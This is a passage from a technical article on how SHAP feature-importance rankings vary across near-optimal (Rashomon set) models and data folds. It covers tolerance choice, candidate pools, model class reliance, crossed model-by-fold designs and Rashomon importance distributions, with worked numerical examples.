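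ε = ε_abs + ε_rel × (loss of the reference model),

where one of the two parts is usually zero. Suppose the best model misclassifies 4% of rows. A relative tolerance of 5% on the error rate admits models with up to 4.2% errors. If the analyst applies the same 5% to accuracy, the limit is 8.8%, and with an absolute tolerance of five percentage points it is 9%.

The measured loss also contains error. Suppose two models are equally accurate, and exactly one of them is right on a fraction q of n test rows. The measured gap between their accuracies then has a standard error of √(q/n), which is 0.7 percentage points when q is 10% and n is 2,000. Among 100 such models, the best would score about 1.25 points above the average by chance. With a tolerance ε of half a point, only about eight of the 100 would qualify, and a different eight would qualify on a new set of test rows. A tolerance well below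 the standard error therefore discards good models largely at random, while a very large one admits models that are actually worse.

One solution is to derive ε from the uncertainty in the measured error. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) suggests using the upper end of a confidence interval around the lowest measured loss, which usually gives a margin proportional to 1/√n. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues used an exact interval for error rates to find the smallest drop in accuracy that would be statistically significant. They trained 1,000 medical image classifiers, with 50 random starts for each combination of five datasets and four architectures. Accuracies within a combination differed by up to 16%, but only two models were significantly worse than the best in their combination.

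That result partly reflects the size of the test sets. With few test images, a significance test can't rule out models that may be much worse, so a small dataset produces a large Rashomon set. Repeating the comparison at several values of ε can at least show whether the conclusion depends on the choice of ε.

### Building the candidate pool

| Way of building the pool | What can differ between models | What the pool misses |
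|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | Everything the model class allows | Models of any other class |
| Different algorithms | The form of the model | Other settings of each algorithm |
| Hyperparameter grid | Complexity and penalties | Good models that no setting produces |
| Random seeds | Starting weights, sampled rows or columns | Other architectures and algorithms |
| Automated machine learning | Algorithms and settings together | Models that the software discarded |

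Analysts can list every near-optimal model for only a few simple model classes. For sparse decision trees (trees with few branches), a program called TreeFARMS finds them all, so the analyst knows the full range of feature rankings within that class.

The accuracy filter can reduce a pool of many algorithms to one or two kinds of model. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models from six families, including linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks, and kept those whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best. On California house prices, 16 models remained, all of them boosting machines. On wine quality, 27 remained: 16 random forests or similar ensembles and 11 boosting machines. When they compared two near-optimal models on the same row, SHAP's top feature differed 12% of the time for wine and 10% for house prices,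 though the house-price figure covers disagreement among boosting machines only.

Models from different families may also make different predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) removes this difference by comparing SHAP values only between models that make the same predictions, while varying the model class.

Ewald and colleagues point out that tuning hyperparameters generally reaches only some of the near-optimal models in a class. The models it misses can rank features differently, as happens with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. In the earlier example of two features correlated at 0.99, the near-optimal range of t ran from −0.3 to 0.7, and x₂ ranked first whenever t was negative. With plenty of data, ridge regression gives t = 0.2 when the penalty is zero, and a stronger penalty moves t towards 0 but never past it. Every model in the grid therefore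 ranks x₁ first, although x₂ ranks first in 30% of the near-optimal range.

Ewald and colleagues propose a method called TruVaRImp that searches algorithms and settings together. It fits a statistical model that predicts the loss of untried settings, then trains the candidates that most reduce uncertainty about which settings are near-optimal. In their tests on real and simulated data, feature importance often varied substantially between model classes.

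The easiest way to produce a set of near-optimal models is to vary the random seed. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets, changing only the starting weights. Nearly all the networks came within 5% of the best accuracy on two datasets, and 51 did on the third. Using Kernel SHAP and four other explanation methods, they found very diverse explanations in most cases.

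### Why a sampled pool gives a lower limit

If every model kept from the pool belongs to the Rashomon set, the range of rankings across the full set is at least as wide as the range across the kept models. For example, if a feature ranks between first and fourth among the kept models, a near-optimal model outside the pool might rank it ninth, but adding models cannot narrow the range.

This reasoning fails if the pool contains models that are not near-optimal. A poor model can be included because it scored well on the test set by chance. It can also be included because analysts usually measure ε from the best model in the pool, which makes the limit too loose if the class contains a better model. Noise from the explainer can also widen the observed range.

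Apicella and colleagues tested how the estimated share of near-optimal models depends on the size of the pool, by resampling their pools of 100 networks:

| Models in the pool | Median standard deviation of the share | Median deviation from the full pool's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.097 | 0.143 |
| 50 | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.012 |

With ten models, the typical deviation is larger than the standard deviation, which suggests a systematic error. A likely reason is that the best of ten models is usually worse than the best of 100, so more of the others come within ε of it.

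*On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) distinguishes two sources of error in such a share, the random choice of models and the random choice of data points. Training more models reduces only the first. The table also does not show how many models are needed to find the extreme rankings. Apicella and colleagues caution that 100 models may not be enough for other datasets or measures.

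### Model class reliance

For some model classes, it is possible to calculate the range of a feature's importance without sampling. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici propose this in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. They define a model's reliance on a feature as

MR(f) = (expected loss when the feature's values come from other, random rows) / (expected loss with the real values).

A value of 1 means that scrambling the feature makes no difference, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the interval from the lowest to the highest reliance in the Rashomon set:

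[MCR₋, MCR₊] = [min MR(f), max MR(f)].

Ideally, the analyst chooses the set's benchmark, called the reference model, in advance. If MCR₊ is low, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, and the analyst can drop it with little loss of predictive performance. If MCR₋ is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on the feature. The interval from MCR₋ to MCR₊ does not depend on the algorithm used to fit the models.

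The two-feature example shows how this works. For models whose weights sum to 2, with ε = 0.005, reliance changes across the near-optimal range as follows:

| t | Reliance on x₁ | Reliance on x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.98 | 4.35 |
| 0.2 (best model) | 3.88 | 2.28 |
| 0.7 | 6.73 | 1.18 |

The model class reliance of x₁ is therefore 1.98 to 6.73, and that of x₂ is 1.18 to 4.35. Calculating the same kind of interval for mean absolute SHAP values gives 0.56 to 1.36 for x₁ and 0.24 to 1.04 for x₂.

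The overlap between the intervals does not prove that any model reverses the order. If one feature's importance ran from 3 to 6 and another's from 2 to 5, the first could still be exactly one unit ahead in every model. To check, the analyst needs both importances from the same model. A variable importance cloud plots each near-optimal model as a point, with one coordinate for each feature's importance. In the table, the points run from (1.98, 4.35) to (6.73, 1.18), so models that rely more on x₁ rely less on x₂, and the order reverses.

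Fisher, Rudin and Dominici also prove a bound that allows for sampling error. To cover the population's interval with high probability, the analyst widens the tolerance by

2B √(ln(3/δ) / (2n)),

and adds a further margin for error in the reliance estimates. B is the largest possible gap between a model's loss and the reference model's loss on one row, and δ is the accepted chance of failure for each end of the interval. With B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the tolerance grows by 0.09 at 1,000 rows and by 0.009 at 100,000. The paper concedes that the resulting intervals are impractically wide and uses the bootstrap in its applications. It gives methods for computing the interval for linear and kernel regression, but leaves the problem open for neural networks, where researchers still have to sample.

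### Average disagreement and the extreme range

A study can report the average disagreement between pairs of models or the full range of each feature's rank. The range tends to grow with the number of models, so ranges from different numbers of models are not comparable. For example, if a feature's importance is normally distributed across near-optimal models, the average gap between two models is 1.13 standard deviations, however many models there are. The expected gap between the highest and lowest values is 3.08 standard deviations with ten models and 5.02 with 100.

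The average τ across pairs of models depends on the mix of models in the pool. Suppose Kendall's τ is 0.95 between any two boosting machines or any two logistic regressions, but 0.5 between a boosting machine and a logistic regression. A pool with 90 boosting machines and ten regressions has an average τ of 0.87, while one with 50 of each has an average of 0.72. The lowest τ is 0.5 in both. Adding twenty boosting machines that differ only in their random seed would raise the average in either pool, but it wouldn't show how far near-optimal models can disagree.

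Ewald and colleagues aim for a representative sample of the near-optimal settings, because oversampling one region could distort later analyses. But the sample is representative only of the distribution from which the analyst draws the settings.

In *Exploration of the Rashomon Set Assists Trustworthy Explanations for Medical Data*, Kobylińska, Krzyziński and colleagues (2023) start with the best model and repeatedly add the near-optimal model that differs most, on average, from those already chosen. They compare models using curves that show how predictions change with each feature, but the same search would work with SHAP rankings. The search finds contrasting models that an average would hide, but only if the candidate pool contains them.

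### Networks that differ only in training randomness

Apicella and colleagues used their pools of 100 networks to test whether a larger Rashomon set means less agreement between explanations. They trained small networks on three tabular datasets and a larger image network on two image datasets. Within each pool they varied the starting weights, the order of the training data, dropout, or all three. They set ε, the allowed drop in test accuracy from the best network, at ten values from 0.001 to 0.03. One of the tabular datasets had 1,000 test rows, so the smallest ε allowed one more mistake than the best network made.

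For every pair of near-optimal networks that predicted the same class for a row, the researchers calculated the overlap between the two networks' top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features by importance. They used four explanation methods, none of which was SHAP.

On the tabular data, varying the starting weights produced smaller Rashomon sets than varying the data order or dropout, but the overlap was usually lower. On the image data, the overlap barely changed as ε grew, even when the sets expanded to nearly the whole pool. Counting near-optimal models is therefore a poor substitute for comparing their explanations.

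The different sources of randomness had more similar effects on the image data than on the tabular data. Apicella and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. One is that chance agreement is more likely for images, because the top 10% of an image's inputs can include about 307 values. But two random lists of the top 10% share a tenth of their features on average, however many features there are. The other reason, that image networks learn similar low-level patterns from any starting point, is more plausible, but the experiment can't test it because the image and tabular networks had different architectures.

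### Automated machine learning and the XHack score

Automated machine learning software trains many kinds of model with many settings, so it produces a varied pool of models as a by-product. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) compared two such packages, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. Each package had two hours per fold in four-fold cross-validation. They tried six performance measures and seven tolerances, from 1% to 25% of the best score.

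Their concern was x-hacking, in which someone picks a near-optimal model because its explanation supports a desired story. They measure the opportunity for it with a score:

XHack = 1 − (largest share of near-optimal models that have the same feature in their top k).

If the most widely shared feature is in the top k of 40% of the models, XHack is 0.6. With tolerances based on AUC, AutoGluon's scores were close to 0 on most datasets when ε was small. H2O's scores were clearly higher and more variable, and the gap remained as ε grew.

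An XHack score of 0 means only that at least one feature is in every model's top k. Woźnica and colleagues interpret it as leaving no room for manipulation, but the other top features can still differ. Suppose one diabetes model has glucose, age and body mass index as its top three, and another has glucose, insulin and blood pressure. XHack is 0 for this pair, although a dishonest analyst could choose between two quite different explanations. The score also can't reach 1. With d features in the dataset, at least one must appear in a fraction k/d or more of the top-k lists, so the score is at most 1 − k/d, which is 0.4 for five features and k = 3. Because this limit depends on d, scores are hard to compare between datasets with different numbers of features.

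The comparison between packages has other problems. Woźnica and colleagues limited H2O to 20 models because of memory errors, while AutoGluon could keep more. Many of AutoGluon's models made similar predictions, and near-duplicates are more likely to share a top feature. The researchers measured importance in AutoGluon's models by shuffling each feature's values, but used weight-based scores for H2O's neural networks. The networks' share of H2O's near-optimal models grew from 12.4% at ε = 1% to 29.9% at ε = 15%, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from mixing two measures. Woźnica and colleagues acknowledge both the cap and the difference in measures. None of the scores used SHAP, so the result does not show that H2O's models would have less stable SHAP rankings.

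### The ten best models on 81 datasets

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, used SHAP on simulated data where they knew the true importance of every feature. They varied the number of features, the correlation between features, the number of nonlinear terms and the number of interactions, each at three levels, and generated a 5,000-row dataset for each of the 81 combinations. For each dataset, they took the ten most accurate models they could find, whose test accuracies were within 3% of one another, and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value.

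The gap between a feature's highest and lowest rank averaged about 10% of the number of features, or two places in a list of 20. Some gaps were much larger. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. Since ten models are a small sample of each Rashomon set, the gaps across the full sets are probably larger.

Wang and colleagues also averaged the Spearman correlation between rankings over all pairs of models. Across datasets, this average had a correlation of 0.79 with how closely a model's SHAP ranking matched the true one, compared with only 0.09 for agreement between the models' predictions. Disagreement between near-optimal models' rankings was therefore a good warning sign that a ranking was wrong. The study's design may explain part of the 0.79 correlation, because the datasets differed in how strongly their features were correlated,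 and strong correlation made SHAP rankings less accurate. Comparing rankings also can't detect a mistake that all ten models share.

### Putting SHAP values on the same scale

Wang and colleagues compared ranks because the size of SHAP values can differ greatly between models. One common cause is that SHAP explains different outputs for different models. For a yes-or-no outcome, SHAP software normally explains the predicted probability p for a random forest, but the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), for a boosting machine.

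Converting the values to ranks removes the difference in units, but the order can still depend on the output. Take an invented model with

log-odds = −1 + 8A + 2B,

where A is a rare finding present in 10% of patients, B is present in half of them, and the two are independent. The mean absolute SHAP values are:

| Output explained | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.44 | 1.00 | A |
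| Probability | 0.09 | 0.21 | B |

A's large weight makes up for its rarity on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, most of that weight has no effect because A can't raise a patient's risk above 100%, while B moves the typical patient from 27% to 73%. Both rows use the same model, patients and background data. If an analyst compared a boosting machine explained in log-odds with a random forest explained in probabilities, a reversal like this would look like relative variability. Explaining probabilities for every model avoids the problem.

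The explainer can also change with the model. The fast algorithm for trees can run without background data by using the number of training rows that went down each branch, whereas Kernel SHAP needs a background sample. The two can give different values for the same tree model because they fill in absent features differently. An analyst can supply the same background data to both, or use Kernel SHAP for every model and accept more explainer noise.

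The amount of noise also differs between models. Müller and colleagues found that 25 sampled subsets, the default in the widely used explanation library Captum, were too few for Kernel SHAP on many of their networks. On one dataset, the explanations for 73 of 99 networks had stabilised by 50 samples, and most of the others needed 75. Müller and colleagues used 300 samples for all their comparisons.

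## How can one experiment separate the two?

A study of folds usually refits one kind of model, and a study of near-optimal models usually trains them all on the same rows. Comparing results from two such studies is risky, because they may differ in sample size, evaluation rows or agreement score. A crossed design measures both kinds of variability in one experiment by fitting every candidate model on every fold:

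1. Set aside the evaluation rows and draw the background data.
2. Split the remaining rows into k folds.
3. Choose m near-optimal candidates, for example by their average loss over the folds.
4. Train each candidate k times, leaving out a different fold each time.
5. Explain all m × k fitted models on the same evaluation rows, with the same background data, explainer settings and output scale, and rank the features in each.

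A "model" in this design is a procedure, such as a random forest with certain settings, because the fitted forest itself changes from fold to fold. Five models on five folds give 25 rankings, which form 300 pairs of three kinds:

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | What the disagreement reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different fold | 50 | Internal variability |
| Same fold, different model | 50 | Relative variability |
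| Both different | 200 | Both together |

Some studies already have most of this layout. Balfaqih and Arief trained all six of their freight models on every random split, so the 20 splits they explained gave 120 rankings. But they compared the models only by their averaged importances and did not use the 300 pairs of different models trained on the same split. The shipments they explained also changed with the split.

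Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, used both kinds of pairs. They applied many methods to the same random splits, then compared each method with itself across splits and with other methods on the same split. However, their methods differed in the importance measure as well as the model. For example, they used the model's own weights for ridge regression, but scores from explanation methods such as DeepLIFT for neural networks. Some of the disagreement between methods would therefore remain even if the models relied on each feature to the same degree.

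### One feature's rank on three folds

Suppose that two near-optimal models give a feature these ranks:

| | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Model B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.00 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.67 |

The total sum of squares adds up the squared distances of the six ranks from their overall average of 2.67, and comes to 13.33. Analysis of variance divides it into three parts:

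- The model part is 10.67. Each model's average is 1.33 away from the overall average, and the squared distance counts once for each of the six ranks.
- The fold part is 0.33. The fold averages are only 0.17, 0.17 and 0.33 away from the overall average, and each squared distance counts twice.
- The interaction is the remaining 2.33.

To measure only variation across folds, an analyst would compare each model's ranks with that model's own average, which gives 0.67 for A and 2.00 for B, or 2.67 in total. To measure only variation between models, the analyst would compare the ranks on each fold with that fold's average, which gives 4.5, 0.5 and 8, or 13.00 in total.

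The two figures add up to 15.67, more than the total of 13.33, because both include the interaction. The variation across folds is the fold part plus the interaction (0.33 + 2.33), and the variation between models is the model part plus the interaction (10.67 + 2.33). Since internal and relative variability overlap in this way, it would be wrong to say that 17% of the variation here is internal and 83% is relative.

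### What the interaction means

If fold and model did not interact, moving from one fold to another would shift the feature's rank by the same amount in both models. In the example, moving from fold 1 to fold 2 drops the feature from first to second in model A but raises it from fourth to third in model B. The gap between the models is three places on fold 1, one on fold 2 and four on fold 3.

Correlated features, such as mean and lowest blood pressure in the earlier example, can easily produce this pattern. A boosting machine may rely on whichever feature fits the training rows slightly better, so its ranking changes from fold to fold. Ridge regression splits the weight between them on every fold, so its ranking hardly changes. The gap between the two models' rankings of mean pressure therefore varies by fold.

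Results from model A alone can't show an interaction between fold and model. Its top feature drops to second place on fold 2, but those training rows could affect every model this way, or model A could respond to them differently from other models. Distinguishing these explanations requires training another model on the same rows.

Using only one fold has a corresponding problem, because the models differ by one place in fold 2 and by four in fold 3. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* includes an experiment on a single split, in which SHAP rankings agreed perfectly between models of the same class but often disagreed between classes. Fixing the split rules out different training data as the cause of the disagreement, but it doesn't show whether the classes would disagree as much, or about the same features, on another split.

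Designs that change one thing at a time have this limitation too. When Apicella and colleagues varied just the starting weights of their networks, they measured the effect for only one data order and one dropout sequence.

### Separating the parts with agreement scores

The three kinds of pairs provide a simple way to estimate each part. For each kind, take the squared difference between the two ranks, average it over the pairs and halve it. In the example this gives:

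| Kind of pair | Half the average squared difference | Parts it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different fold | 0.67 | Fold + interaction |
| Same fold, different model | 4.33 | Model + interaction |
| Both different | 3.83 | Model + fold + interaction |

Subtracting the rows from one another gives estimated variances of 3.17 for the model, −0.50 for the fold and 1.17 for the interaction. A variance can't be negative, so the −0.50 is sampling error from using so few ranks. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, follows the usual convention of setting such estimates to zero.

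Dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom gives a mean square, and the mean squares lead to the same estimates. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto show that in a crossed design with random effects, the mean square for either factor also includes variation from the interaction. Each factor's mean square should therefore be compared with the interaction's, which is 1.17 here. The mean square for fold is only 0.17, so there is no sign of a fold effect common to both models. The mean square for model is 10.67, but with only two models and three folds, the model effect isn't significant at the 5% level (p = 0.09).

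The same subtraction works for whole rankings, because Spearman's ρ is 1 minus a multiple of the summed squared rank differences. Suppose ρ averages 0.90 for the same model on different folds, 0.70 for different models on the same fold, and 0.65 when both differ. The total disagreement is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. The model accounts for 0.25 of this (0.90 − 0.65), the fold for 0.05 (0.70 − 0.65), and their interaction for the remaining 0.05. The same split works for Kendall's τ and top-k overlap, but not for the Jaccard index, which doesn't rise in proportion to the number of shared features.

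If an analyst uses importance values instead of ranks, some of the variation may not affect the order of the features. For example, if one model's SHAP values are all twice as large as another's, both models rank the features the same way. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate written responses, separates effects that shift every score from effects that reorder the responses. The same distinction applies to SHAP values, where only effects that reorder the features matter for a ranking.

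The tutorial also distinguishes between fixed and random models. An analyst treats models as fixed when comparing only a few specific ones, and as random when they stand for all the models that might reasonably have been used. For near-optimal models, this wider set is usually of more interest, but the answer then depends on how well the candidate pool represents the Rashomon set.

### Repeats and the number of folds

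With only one ranking for each combination of model and fold, the interaction also contains noise. A feature's rank may shift in model A on fold 2 because of those training rows, the training seed or the explainer's random draws. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* has the same problem, with one score per combination, and treats its highest-order interaction as error.

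Repeating each combination separates the interaction from noise. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) crosses training seeds with maps in a simulated grid world and evaluates each trained network on each map several times. Differences between repeated evaluations measure the noise, so the remaining interaction shows how much the relative difficulty of the maps depends on the network. For SHAP rankings, the repeats would be new explainer runs and new training seeds, as described earlier.

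Unequal averaging can also distort the comparison, as with the freight models. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) reports how the AUC of models of coral heat stress varied with the training seed and the data partition. For models trained across several data holders, the standard deviation was 0.05 to 0.08 across ten seeds within a partition, and 0.03 to 0.05 across ten partitions. Part of this difference comes from the calculation, because the partition figure uses AUCs averaged over the ten seeds. Averaging removes most of the seed noise and the seed-partition interaction, while the seed figure contains both in full.

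A small grid can also give the wrong answer about which source of variation is larger. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) compares five language models on a task in which the random seed chose the topic. With three seeds, the topic seemed to explain 2% of the variation and the model 94%, but with nine, the topic explained 69% and the model 14%. Because the five models tended to behave alike on a given topic, the 45 runs provided only as much information as 12 independent ones. The paper concludes that more seeds would have been a better use of the budget than more models.

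Training 20 models on each of three folds gives 60 SHAP rankings but only three training sets. If those three are alike, adding more models won't show how much the rankings depend on the data.

### Two methods on two halves of the data

Klau (2020) used a small crossed design on leukaemia data in the doctoral thesis *Addressing the challenges of uncertainty in regression models*. Appendix B of the thesis reprints *Sampling uncertainty versus method uncertainty*, a paper Klau wrote with Martin-Magniette, Boulesteix and Hoffmann. Sampling uncertainty is the variation in results from applying the same analysis to different samples, so it corresponds to internal variability. Method uncertainty is the variation from applying different analyses to the same sample. It is broader than relative variability because the methods had to be defensible but did not have to be equally accurate.

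Klau and colleagues randomly split the patients into two halves and applied two methods to each half, which gave four results. Write s(m, h) for the result of method m on half h, and H for an agreement score. Their two measures are

sampling agreement of method m = H(s(m, 1), s(m, 2))

method agreement = ½ [H(s(1, 1), s(2, 1)) + H(s(1, 2), s(2, 2))].

Low agreement means high uncertainty. The split was repeated 100 times and the scores were averaged. When there were more than two methods, they were compared in pairs.

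They studied three tasks in acute myeloid leukaemia. In the first, they used versions of the lasso, a regression method that gives most features a weight of zero, to select features for predicting survival. They ran it with molecular data alone and again with clinical data added. In the second, random forests with four settings ranked 17,389 genes by how well they predicted resistance to the initial treatment. In the third, they used five statistical tests to look for genes whose activity differed between resistant and other patients.

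| Task | Patients | Score | Same method, different halves | Different methods, same half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, molecular data | 176 | Jaccard | 0.00 | 0.35 to 0.50 |
| Lasso, clinical data added | 149 | Jaccard | 0.00 to 0.12 | 0.17 to 0.27 |
| Random forest rankings | 488 | Top-500 Spearman | 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.77 to 0.87 |
| Tests of gene activity | 241 | Jaccard | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.95 |

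The top-500 Spearman correlation gives all genes below 500th place the same rank, so the order of thousands of unimportant genes doesn't affect it.

Klau and colleagues conclude that sampling uncertainty was very high in all three tasks and that method uncertainty was smaller but not negligible. Method agreement depended heavily on which methods they compared. Two closely related tests of gene activity, edgeR and glm.edgeR, had a Jaccard index of 0.95. The scores of 0.01 all involve DESeq, which selected an average of 2.5 genes per half, while the other tests selected at least 192. Even if the other lists had contained every gene that DESeq selected, the index would have been only about 0.01.

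Some of the apparent method uncertainty was also noise. When Klau and colleagues reran the same random forest on the same half with a new seed, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.86, about the same as between forests with different settings. They conclude that the scores for the forests reflect the method's randomness rather than its settings. Rerunning the same lasso method on molecular data gave a Jaccard index of 0.43 to 0.52, so the disagreement between the standard lasso and one of its variants, which had an index of 0.50, may be noise as well.

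The four results form six pairs, but the two measures use only four of them. The other two pairs, in which both the method and the half differ, would have shown how much of the disagreement between methods was consistent across the halves. By the subtraction described earlier, the consistent part equals the same-method correlation minus the correlation when both differ. For the forests, the same-method correlation was only about 0.05, and Klau and colleagues' simulations suggest that the correlation when both differ can't fall much below zero with lists this long. A consistent difference between settings could therefore explain at most about 0.08 of the disagreement, which was between 0.13 and 0.23.

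The balance changed in larger datasets with a stronger signal. In a dataset of 1,545 tumours, where the task was to tell breast tissue from other tissue, the average correlation was 0.40 to 0.77 between halves, depending on the settings, and 0.53 between settings. When Klau and colleagues repeated the analysis on subsets of 100 to 1,200 tumours, agreement between halves rose with sample size, while agreement between settings fell slightly. This fits the two-feature example with a fixed tolerance, where more data reduced only the internal variability.

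In one small example, method uncertainty was clearly the larger of the two. Two linear regressions predicted body fat, one from age and height and the other from age, height and weight. The correlation between predictions across halves of the data was 0.75 and 0.97 for the two models, but the correlation between the models was only 0.20. But weight is a strong predictor of body fat, so the model without it is unlikely to be near-optimal, and the example compares predictions instead of rankings. None of the three leukaemia tasks used SHAP either. The forests, for example, ranked genes by the Gini index, which measures how much the splits on a gene help to separate the classes.

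### Why halves and folds give different answers

Disjoint halves show far more of the variation due to data than overlapping folds do, as the earlier comparison of resampling designs showed. Neither design changes the model part in this way, because models trained on the same rows share all of them in both cases. Suppose that an importance behaves like an average, with a sampling variance of 1 at full sample size, that switching models adds a variance of 0.5 at any sample size, and that there is no interaction. The same data and models then give these results:

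| Design | Variance due to data | Variance due to model | Larger source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint halves | 2.00 | 0.50 | Data |
| Bootstrap samples | 1.00 | 0.50 | Data |
| Five folds | 0.31 | 0.50 | Model |
| Ten folds | 0.12 | 0.50 | Model |

Crossing models with folds therefore doesn't by itself settle which source is larger, because the size of the data part still depends on how the analyst resampled. It does make the comparison fair in other respects, such as the evaluation rows and the score. Overlap between folds also shrinks any interaction between model and fold, since the interaction also comes from changes in the training rows.

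Klau and colleagues acknowledge that halving the sample may overstate both kinds of uncertainty for the full dataset, but they preferred it to the bootstrap. Bootstrap samples share patients, and an outlier drawn several times can badly distort the results when there are far more genes than patients. They also argue that a pessimistic figure is probably closer to what another research group would find with new patients. The near-zero agreement in their study and the fold correlations of around 0.9 in the applied papers discussed earlier come from different data and methods, but the designs alone would produce a large gap. Rankings of equally important features can reach a correlation of 0.88 across ten folds, but their correlation across halves would average 0.

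### Rashomon importance distributions

Instead of using the same candidates on every fold, Donnelly and colleagues find the near-optimal models again for each resample, as mentioned earlier. They pool the importances into a Rashomon importance distribution. In their method, a model is a single fitted function, such as a decision tree with particular splits, and not a procedure to refit. For each feature j, the steps are:

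1. Draw a bootstrap sample of n rows from the dataset.
2. Find every model in the class whose loss on that sample is within ε of the lowest.
3. Calculate the importance of feature j in each of these models, using the same bootstrap sample.
4. For any value v, calculate the fraction of the models in which the importance is at most v.
5. Repeat with new bootstrap samples and average the fractions.

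With B bootstrap samples D₁, …, D_B and their Rashomon sets R₁, …, R_B, the estimate is

RIDⱼ(v) = (1/B) Σ_b [ number of models f in R_b with φⱼ(f, D_b) ≤ v ] / [ number of models in R_b ].

Here φⱼ(f, D_b) is the importance of feature j in model f, measured on sample D_b. It can be the mean absolute SHAP value or any other measure with a limited range. Evaluating the formula at every v gives the whole distribution, from which the analyst can compute an average, a median or an interval.

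Every bootstrap sample has the same weight, no matter how many near-optimal models it has. If one of two samples has ten near-optimal models and the other has 10,000, each set contributes half of the average. Pooling all 10,010 models would give the larger set 99.9% of the weight.

Donnelly and colleagues prove two main results. One gives the number of bootstrap samples needed for an accurate estimate. For any chosen v, the estimate is within t of its value for unlimited bootstrap samples, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

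B ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

Keeping the error to at most 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 738 bootstrap samples. This guarantee covers only the error from using a limited number of bootstrap samples, so drawing more doesn't make up for having few rows in the original dataset.

The other result, about the true process that generated the data, assumes that models whose losses are distributed like those of the true process also have feature importances similar to those of that process. Under this assumption, the estimated distribution of importance approaches that of the true process as the number of bootstrap samples grows and the two loss distributions converge. Donnelly and colleagues show in the supplementary material that the assumption holds with unlimited data when the true process and the candidate models are linear regressions and importance is the weight on each feature. They prove a similar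 result for generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature.

The theorem requires the loss distributions to converge, which is a demanding condition. In the linear case, they converge only if the tolerance ε shrinks towards zero. If ε stays at 0.005 in the two-feature example, the condition fails, and the weight of x₁ ranges from 0.7 to 1.7 across the near-optimal models even with unlimited data, although its true value is 1.2.

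Donnelly and colleagues also tested the method on four simulated processes, measuring a feature's importance by how much the loss rises when its values are shuffled. The method separated all the relevant features from the irrelevant ones, as did four of the other methods they tried. Its intervals, calculated from a single training set, contained the true process's importance in 95% of comparisons with new datasets. When they generated 50 new datasets from each process, the intervals from different datasets had a median Jaccard similarity of 0.69. For the processes with noise, model class reliance and variable importance clouds, which use the Rashomon set of one dataset, scored below 0.55.

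The method takes a lot of computation and needs a model class whose Rashomon set can be computed, such as sparse decision trees or linear models. For a dataset of about 14,700 cells and 100 genes, finding the set took an average of 52 minutes per bootstrap sample, or about 27 days for 738 samples run one after another. A partial list of models may be enough for some purposes. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares feature rankings based on the best tree, the best 100 trees and at least 10,000 trees, using 20 bootstrap samples per dataset. On a banking dataset, Kendall's τ with the ranking from the largest set was −0.22 for the best tree alone and 0.64 for the best 100. On a diabetes dataset, the figures were 0.71 and 0.89.

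### Splitting the pooled distribution again

A Rashomon importance distribution accounts for both changes of data and changes of model, but pooling hides how much each contributes. Suppose that half of the pooled importances of a feature are 1 and half are 3. Either of these situations could produce that result:

| | Sets from half of the resamples | Sets from the other half | Variance within sets | Variance between set averages |
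|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | Half the models at 1, half at 3 | Half the models at 1, half at 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Resamples disagree | All models at 1 | All models at 3 | 0 | 1 |

The pooled distributions are identical, with an average of 2 and a variance of 1. To tell the situations apart, the analyst has to keep track of which resample each importance came from and divide the variance:

pooled variance = average variance within sets + variance between set averages.

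Variance within the sets comes from differences between near-optimal models on the same data, including any interaction between model and resample. Variance between the set averages comes from resampling, which changes both the rows used to measure importance and the models in the set. Measuring every importance on the same evaluation rows would remove the first of these effects. The pooled distributions also describe one feature at a time, so to study changes in rank, the analyst must rank the features within each model before pooling.

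A partial split can add information, as in Donnelly and colleagues' analysis of HIV, which used decision trees to predict which infected cells had high levels of HIV RNA. In the pooled distribution, the gene LINC00486 was the most likely of the 100 genes to have an importance above zero, with a probability of 78.4%. If the remaining 21.6% had come entirely from disagreement between resamples, every near-optimal tree would have relied on the gene in 78.4% of the resamples, and none would have relied on it in the rest.

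They also calculated model class reliance for each of the 738 resamples, and the gene's interval included zero in 96.2% of them. At least one near-optimal tree in each of those resamples did not rely on the gene, so the trees must have disagreed within many of the resamples. But a single tree among thousands can extend an interval to zero, so the 96.2% doesn't measure how much of the total variance came from that disagreement.

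## What did studies find when they measured both?

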